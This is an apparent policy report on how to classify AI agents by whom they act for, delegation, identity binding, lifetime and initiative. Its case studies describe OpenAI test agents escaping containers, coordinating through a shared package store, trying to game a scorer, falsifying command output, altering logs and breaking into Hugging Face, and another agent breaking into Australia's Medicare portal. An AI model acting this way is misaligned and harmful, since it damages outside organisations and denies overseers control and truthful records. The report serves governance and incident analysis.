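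These figures measure disclosure rather than safety, since a company may run tests and keep the results private. The 30 agents were also prominent products, so they may not represent the many agents that companies build for their own use. Still, if the makers of well-known agents publish this little, outsiders would often be unable to apply even a perfect classification. For example, a buyer can check whether an agent runs in a browser, but only the vendor may know whether it earns a commission on hotel rooms.

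### The case against a single standard

A new classification may not be needed. Fisher and Galluzzo argue in NIST's August post that identity systems have had many of the same problems for decades as they now have with agents. People share passwords, companies issue keys that last too long, and programs get more access than they need. Standards for these problems already exist or are in development. For example, an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions than a scope such as "pay", which could help with a limit like Alice's $600. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) likewise proposes extending companies' existing systems rather than replacing them.

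This seems to be the majority view among people who deal with NIST. Galluzzo said they were divided between evolution and revolution, with more favoring evolution. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that many respondents to a separate consultation on securing agents wanted each agent to have a unique, verifiable credential, and it calls agent identity "its own sub-debate". But people who choose to write to a standards institute are not a random sample, and companies that sell identity systems have an interest in building on them.

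Existing standards appear to be insufficient. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members develop some of them, told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents rely on "is still maturing in its use and deployment". NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten of its tenets. Fisher and Galluzzo find consumer agents particularly hard because a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer. According to Biometric Update, the Kantara Initiative decided that agents needed a separate risk framework partly because people can create agents without any standard process for issuing credentials and can copy those agents at scale.

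Even complete identity standards would provide only part of what a classification needs. They can establish which program is making a request and what it may do, but they have no field for who profits from the response. A reader commenting on the NIST post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach, not what it does with that access.

A fixed list of types could also become outdated. Someone who wrote one in 2022 would probably not have included a named character that submits code to open-source projects and publishes blog posts about the people who reject its code. The list would be hard to change once a law or a large contract depended on it. Companies would also have a reason to describe a product as whichever type had the lightest rules.

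The lack of a standard also causes problems. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government has no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). If one agency registers an agent by its sponsor and another by its software, an official may not be able to tell from the records whether they are the same agent. Agreeing on a few facts to record would solve this, even if the agencies did not agree on types of agent.

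### Types or attributes

Types are easy to remember and easy to refer to briefly in a rule. They work less well when an agent belongs to several at once, as Alice's agent does if it writes to hotels as "Marta". An alternative is to record each attribute separately and assign no overall type.

A list of types that captured every distinction made so far would be very long. An act either has an individual user behind it or does not (2 options), the vendor either keeps some control or does not (2), and the agent either uses a persona or does not (2). The agent can present its authority in three ways, and its actions can start in four. This gives:

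2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 combinations

Process, memory, credential, identity and purpose can each end with the task or outlast it. Including them multiplies the total by 2⁵, or 32:

96 × 32 = 3,072 combinations

Some of these would be rare and others would make little sense, but no one could remember even a tenth of them. A record needs only ten entries to express them all. For the agent that writes as Marta, a record with some of the entries combined might look like this:

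| Attribute | Entry | When it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for | Alice | If she hands the account to somebody else |
| Vendor's role | Runs the agent and earns commission | When the vendor changes its terms |
| Name shown to others | Marta, from Alice's office | Whenever Alice edits the settings |
| How it presents authority | Its own identity, acting for Alice | From one service to another |
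| What outlasts the task | Memory, identity and a standing delegation | When Alice or the host deletes or revokes them |
| What started this run | A timer | Every run |

The last column partly answers the question in NIST's concept paper of whether identity information should be fixed or depend on the task. Whom the agent acts for can be kept in a register for months, but what started a run belongs in a log because it may be different an hour later.

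Records like this take effort to maintain, and an out-of-date entry can be worse than a blank one because people will rely on it. Some entries depend on the vendor's honesty, and the AI Agent Index gives little reason to expect vendors to volunteer them. Not every service should see the whole record. A hotel may need to know that somebody has authorised a payment, but not that the request came from a timer in Alice's house.

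People who make rules will still want types, and they can derive them from the recorded attributes. Thakker's division between business and personal work depends only on whom the agent acts for. A consumer regulator might group all agents whose vendors earn commission, while a security team might group those whose credentials outlast their tasks. Each could change its groups without having the agents registered again. The same record could include Bent's five dimensions, since what an agent can do matters as well as whom it acts for.

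## How the distinctions change the risks of deployed agents

Keeping records like this is worthwhile only if the entries change how somebody handles a risk. The claim to test is that two agents with the same model and tools can differ in whom they harm, who can stop them, what evidence remains afterwards and who is accountable for the damage. If so, each distinction should point to a particular kind of failure and to somebody who can address it.

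| Distinction | Characteristic failure | Useful control | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The agent favours a party its user doesn't know about | Disclosure of commissions, and a view of the options the agent rejected | Whoever writes the agent's instructions, often the vendor |
| Delegation | The agent uses valid authority for something its principal never wanted | Narrow tokens that name the agent, and a shared budget | The issuer of the token and the service that accepts it |
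| Binding | Nobody can trace an act to one agent, or the agent to anyone answerable | A separate identity for each agent, a named sponsor and logs | The operator |
| Lifetime | Access, notes or tools stay behind after the agent has ended | Expiry dates, and a shutdown that covers everything the agent left | The operator, prompted by the sponsor |
| Initiative | The agent acts, or fails to act, while nobody is watching | A log of what started each run, and approval for risky acts | Whoever granted the standing authority and set the trigger |

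A different party can be responsible for each part of a single deployment. For example, Alice's hosted agent might book the wrong room overnight after the host wrote its instructions, an authorization server issued its token, the hotel accepted the token and Alice set the timer.

### One mistake in four deployments

Suppose the travel program misreads a date and reserves rooms for the wrong night, at $150 each with no refund.

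When Alice uses the agent for herself, she loses $150, and the hotel will expect her to pay. She can switch the agent off. If it used her login, the hotel can't tell from its records whether she or the agent chose the night.

The airline uses the program to find rooms for 180 passengers after a cancellation. The same mistake costs it $27,000 (180 × $150) and leaves the passengers with nowhere to sleep. They didn't ask for the booking, so they didn't check the date, and they discover the problem at the hotel desk. The airline has the logs, can stop the program and would have trouble blaming the software, as Air Canada did.

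At the travel firm, the mistake comes in a supplier update and affects every firm that uses the product. The firm can stop using it, but only the supplier can correct it, and the supplier may also hold the only detailed logs. Customers will still complain to the firm. If the employee who set up the product has left and nobody replaced them as sponsor, the complaints may not reach anyone who knows whom to call.

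When an agent books a room under a persona, the hotel has a reservation from a named character with an email address. If nobody arrives and the character's card is declined, the hotel bears the loss and has nobody to pursue. The mail provider or the payment company can close the persona's account, but the operator may stay anonymous, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did.

The airline lost 180 times as much as Alice because its program booked 180 times as many rooms, not because of whom the agent acted for. The deployments differed in who discovered the mistake, who could correct it and whether the person who lost money could find anybody to ask.

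### What separate runs contained in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. Each agent ran in its own container, which was supposed to isolate it from the other agents and the internet.

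METR and Redwood Research, non-profits that study the risks of AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate containers used a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so as to trick it or tamper with it.

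The separation did contain some of what the agents tried. When one agent took control of the machine it ran on and tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it needed a flaw in another service to get out. Narrow credentials also limited what agents could reach. One agent obtained a Hugging Face server's temporary credential and could use it to read about that server, but the system denied its requests for wider access.

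The weak point was a store of software packages that the containers shared. Agents needed it to install programs, and OpenAI gave many of them the same credential for it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began leaving each other notes in the store in May, starting with a request for a missing file. The credential already let them write files, so they did not have to exploit a flaw.

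By early July their activity had knocked the store offline. OpenAI then took it down, revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving the shared credential to new runs and blocked the routes the agents had abused. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day an agent that had concluded it couldn't solve its task honestly used the permissions it still had to start a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names.

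Ending each run did not help much either, because what the agents had learned outlasted them. The agent that started the new board passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget. Agents also recruited volunteers to end their own runs so that the rest could see how the scorer treated a submission. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI adds that the model behind most of the attack had been in training while the first message board existed. If it picked up the habit there, the habit was stored in its weights, and putting an expiry date on processes or credentials could not remove it.

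Tracing the attack to its source also took time. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers. The two companies found the same stolen credentials, hostname and outside storage account. OpenAI was the agents' developer, operator and principal, so there was little room for dispute about whose they were, but it still had to work this out from traces.

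A better register of agents would not have been enough either, because OpenAI's staff knew which evaluation was responsible and had the power to stop it. A security alert on 27 June led them to the first message board and the evaluation behind it, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the agents' messages were at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

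The evidence has gaps. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts. In more than 7% of them, agents had deliberately falsified the output of a command, though the falsifications the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some logs, but apparently not the ones the transcripts came from. OpenAI chose the period investigated, and the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check OpenAI's own report. They took no payment from OpenAI.

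### The Medicare portal and the delay in reporting it

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Someone at OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine, and the website refused it certain information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying the agent chose to "scale the fence". The agent reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and Marles called the impact relatively minor.

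Press accounts differ slightly on why OpenAI ran the agent, but OpenAI is the principal in both. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to look into medicine spending, which suggests that somebody wanted the answer. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as calling the work an internal evaluation, in which case the company wanted to know how well the model did. Either way, OpenAI gave the instruction, owned the agent, could have stopped it and stood to benefit from the result.

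The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct how the news travelled.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
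| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It then wrote to an address where the public reports security problems, and Services Australia's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days instead of 83, apparently because it counts from the American date.

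The flaw stayed open for all 88 days. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept any access, so the agent may have been gone within the hour, but anybody else could have got in the same way. How long the flaw stayed open mattered much more to the people running the portal than how long the agent lasted.

Nobody discovered the agent from the portal's records. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion that nobody might have discovered the break-in without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that waiting had been wrong, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The evidence that tied the act to an agent was in OpenAI's own files and was expensive to find. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day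 reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, and it has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

First reports from the party that holds the evidence can also be incomplete. In September Marles said that the agents' contact with three other Australian websites, including one belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared entirely normal. According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to the Medicare portal.

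Responsibility for the break-in is still unsettled. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Albanese promised legislation, planned for 2027, to make reporting compulsory and create a regulator that can impose penalties. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (Jose, Reuters) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a duty to report and acknowledged that it had been up to them whether to notify.

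### The two incidents on every row

| Distinction | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | OpenAI, through a security test | OpenAI, through a research test |
| Delegation | A shared credential for one internal service, then other people's exposed credentials, which nobody had delegated | None, because the agent got in without an account or password |
| Binding | Indirect: matching credentials, a hostname and a storage account | OpenAI's records of its own runs |
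| Lifetime | Separate runs, but messages, keys and accounts outlasted them | No sign of continued access, but the flaw stayed open |
| Initiative | OpenAI started the runs, and the agents decided to attack | OpenAI started the run, and the agent decided to break in |

The entries for principal and initiative are practically identical for the two incidents, and they would be the same for a vast number of OpenAI's test runs that harmed nobody, so they could not have singled out the incidents in advance. Initiative is also a poor fit because a person or a test assigned the task in both cases. The agents chose an unacceptable way to do it, which is a matter of autonomy under the earlier definitions. Somebody who worried only about agents that start work unprompted would have overlooked these agents.

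Delegation also shows a limit of the scheme. Controls on tokens only restrict agents that need a token, and the Medicare agent did not need one.

The distinctions of binding and lifetime are more useful. They show that OpenAI needed to know which run had written to the shared store, and that a cleanup had to cover anything one agent could have left there for another. In the Medicare case, they show that the company with the evidence and the agency with the flaw were different organisations, so someone had to have a duty to pass the information on.

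### Ping Identity's ranking

The Ping Identity executives whose agent types appeared earlier also ranked them by risk. SC Media reports that Gaurav Sharma, a vice president, ranked employee agents lowest and called them not that risky. Partner agents ranked next because they deal with more than one person, for example when they schedule a meeting. Workload agents ranked higher because they operate across a whole domain. Agents that run workflows across an entire organisation, such as those embedded in a supplier's software, ranked highest.

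Sharma's reasons all concern how far an agent can reach. An agent with access to ten systems can do more damage than an agent with access to a single inbox, and a company usually has less control over software that its supplier runs. But if reach makes an agent risky, a company could measure reach directly. A supplier's agent that can only read a list of public holidays would then rate as less risky than an employee's agent with access to the payroll.

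The ranking is a judgement by people who sell products for managing agents, and SC Media's account of it gives no incident counts or loss figures. Other evidence only partly supports it. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, a company's instructions led most models to act against the customer's interests, which supports caution about agents controlled by someone else. But the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied looked more like personal assistants, and they still disclosed secrets and obeyed strangers. Neither study compared Ping's types with one another.

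Sharma also warned that many companies run agents with a setting that skips permission requests. The setting he named belongs to Claude Code, which SC Media gives as an example of an employee agent. An agent in the lowest risk group can therefore run with most of its guardrails off.

The ranking is also about risk to the company that uses the agents, so outsiders might rank them differently. OpenAI's test agents are most like Ping's workload agents, because OpenAI built them and ran them on infrastructure it managed. The organisations that had to clean up after them included one that was not an OpenAI customer and had never agreed to take part in a test.

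### The case for ranking by autonomy and permissions

Ping's reasoning leads naturally to a rival view that the distinctions between principals, personas and the rest are mostly a distraction. On this view, risk depends on what an agent can do, what it is allowed to do and how much of its activity nobody checks. An agent that can't spend money can't overspend, whether it acts for Alice, for an airline or for a character called Marta. Similarly, the earlier formula for the maximum loss from a stolen credential doesn't include whose agent it is.

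*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for part of this view. It holds that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the greater the risks to people. The paper divides systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between set paths, then calls tools, then decides whether the program takes another step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code of its own, and the paper argues that nobody should build systems that do this without constraints.

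Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), use four dimensions:

- Autonomy is how far the agent can act without direction from outside.
- Efficacy is how much it can change its environment, which depends on its abilities and on whether that environment is simulated, digital or physical.
- Goal complexity is how complicated the goals are that it can pursue, for example whether it can break a large aim into steps.
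- Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

Together the four give a profile of the agent. The travel program would have much the same profile in all four deployments, except for what each one lets it access.

The July attack supports the rival view. The agents were highly capable, wrote their own code and pursued a goal through many steps over several days. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Those facts would have given better grounds for concern than the fact that OpenAI was the principal.

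The attack also shows how the measurements can go wrong. OpenAI meant its test environment to keep the agents' efficacy low, since a contained agent can change very little outside its container, but the agents raised their efficacy by getting out. A profile based on the intended environment, or a list of the permissions the agents were supposed to have, would have understated the risk.

One reply is that the rival measures show how much can go wrong, while the distinctions show who is affected, how long the problem lasts and who must act. In the Medicare case, for example, OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least 29 days while Services Australia did not. A rule requiring the operator to notify the owner of the affected system within a few days would have shortened that delay, but a perfect estimate of the agent's autonomy would not have. Some governments find it useful to map risks this way.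 GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* describes a report that maps each risk to those who can act on it and identifies the risks that nobody can currently act on.

That reply oversimplifies, though. How long an agent and its credentials last affects how much can go wrong as well as for how long. The flight-booking experiment suggests that whom an agent serves can change the chance of harm even when the model, tools and permissions stay the same. The purpose of a deployment also affects which safeguards run. OpenAI claims that its product guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but the agents were under test and ran without them. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked this claim.

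The reply also overstates how much the Medicare case supports the whole set of distinctions. Imposing a duty to report requires identifying an operator and setting a deadline, but not knowing whether the agent had a persona or how its token was structured. Somebody with time for only a few entries should probably record what the agent can do, what it is allowed to access, who runs it and whom it acts for, and add the rest for agents that could cause serious damage.

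We do not yet know which classification best predicts harm. Mitchell and colleagues argue from concepts and examples, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and neither paper tests its levels against a record of incidents. Ping's executives gave reasons but no counts. The distinctions between principal, delegation, binding, lifetime and initiative have not been tested this way either, and they fit the two incidents above partly because someone applied them after the event.

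A fair comparison would need records of harmless agents as well as harmful ones. Otherwise a feature that nearly every agent has, such as internet access, looks like a cause of harm. OpenAI's review comes closer to such a comparison than most, because it covers billions of evaluation and training runs, including those with incidents. It could show whether shared credentials or longer runs were associated with more misconduct. But OpenAI was the principal in all those runs, so the data cannot show how misconduct varies between principals.

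### Agents that declare nothing

Any scheme that relies on agents to describe themselves will miss some of the most important cases. An agent that hides what it is doesn't appear in any record, and an agent's record becomes false when the agent is hijacked. For example, Alice's agent still presents a token in her name after instructions in a hotel review have hijacked it.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) writes that some agents sign their requests, but others work inside the customer's own browser or phone, and the service may see exactly what it would see if the customer were clicking. He therefore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action. The briefing and the appeals over Amazon and Perplexity both leave open how many agents will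 ever identify themselves.

He proposes that when an agent presents evidence, the service should check who runs the agent and whether the person's permission covers this exact action, has expired or has been cancelled. With or without evidence, the service should limit any action with serious consequences. It can cap spending, ask the person again before anything unusual or irreversible, send them a receipt and offer a way to undo the action.

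Suppose a hotel adopts the second half. It asks the account holder to confirm on their phone any booking over $500, and lets them cancel without charge for 24 hours. When Alice's hijacked agent tries to book the $590 suite, the hotel messages Alice to ask whether she wants it. The hotel doesn't need to know that an agent made the request or that somebody had hijacked it. If she misses the message, the suite isn't booked. If the agent picks a $480 room instead, the booking goes through, but Alice gets a receipt and has a day to cancel.

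This is a good answer for agents that act as customers, although it has weaknesses. An agent that can read Alice's messages might answer the question for her, so the hotel has to send the question somewhere the agent cannot reach. People who get too many questions say yes without thinking. The limits also apply to human customers, who may resent confirming a purchase twice because software might have made it. A cap on each account does little to stop hundreds of accounts that work together, as OpenAI's agents did.

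Limits on actions also don't stop a break-in. The Medicare agent found a flaw that let it give the server instructions through the public reporting interface. It never requested a service that the portal could have capped or confirmed, so the defence needed was ordinary security. Kwon, from the company whose agent got in, told the Australian inquiry that organisations there should invest more in safeguards for their websites, which is sound advice.

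The distinctions become useful again once something has gone wrong. A receipt has to reach the person the agent acted for. If forty customers cancel rooms on the same morning, the hotel needs to find out whether one vendor's update caused it, and it can't learn that from the limits alone. Both tasks are harder when agents don't identify themselves, so services have a reason to reward those that do, perhaps with higher limits.

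Loosemore doesn't know whether his approach will work for benefits, health or housing, although early payment schemes suggest that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together. A hotel can return $590, but if a patient's agent cancels an operation by mistake, the hospital may already have given the slot to somebody else, so it would have to rely on asking the patient before cancelling.
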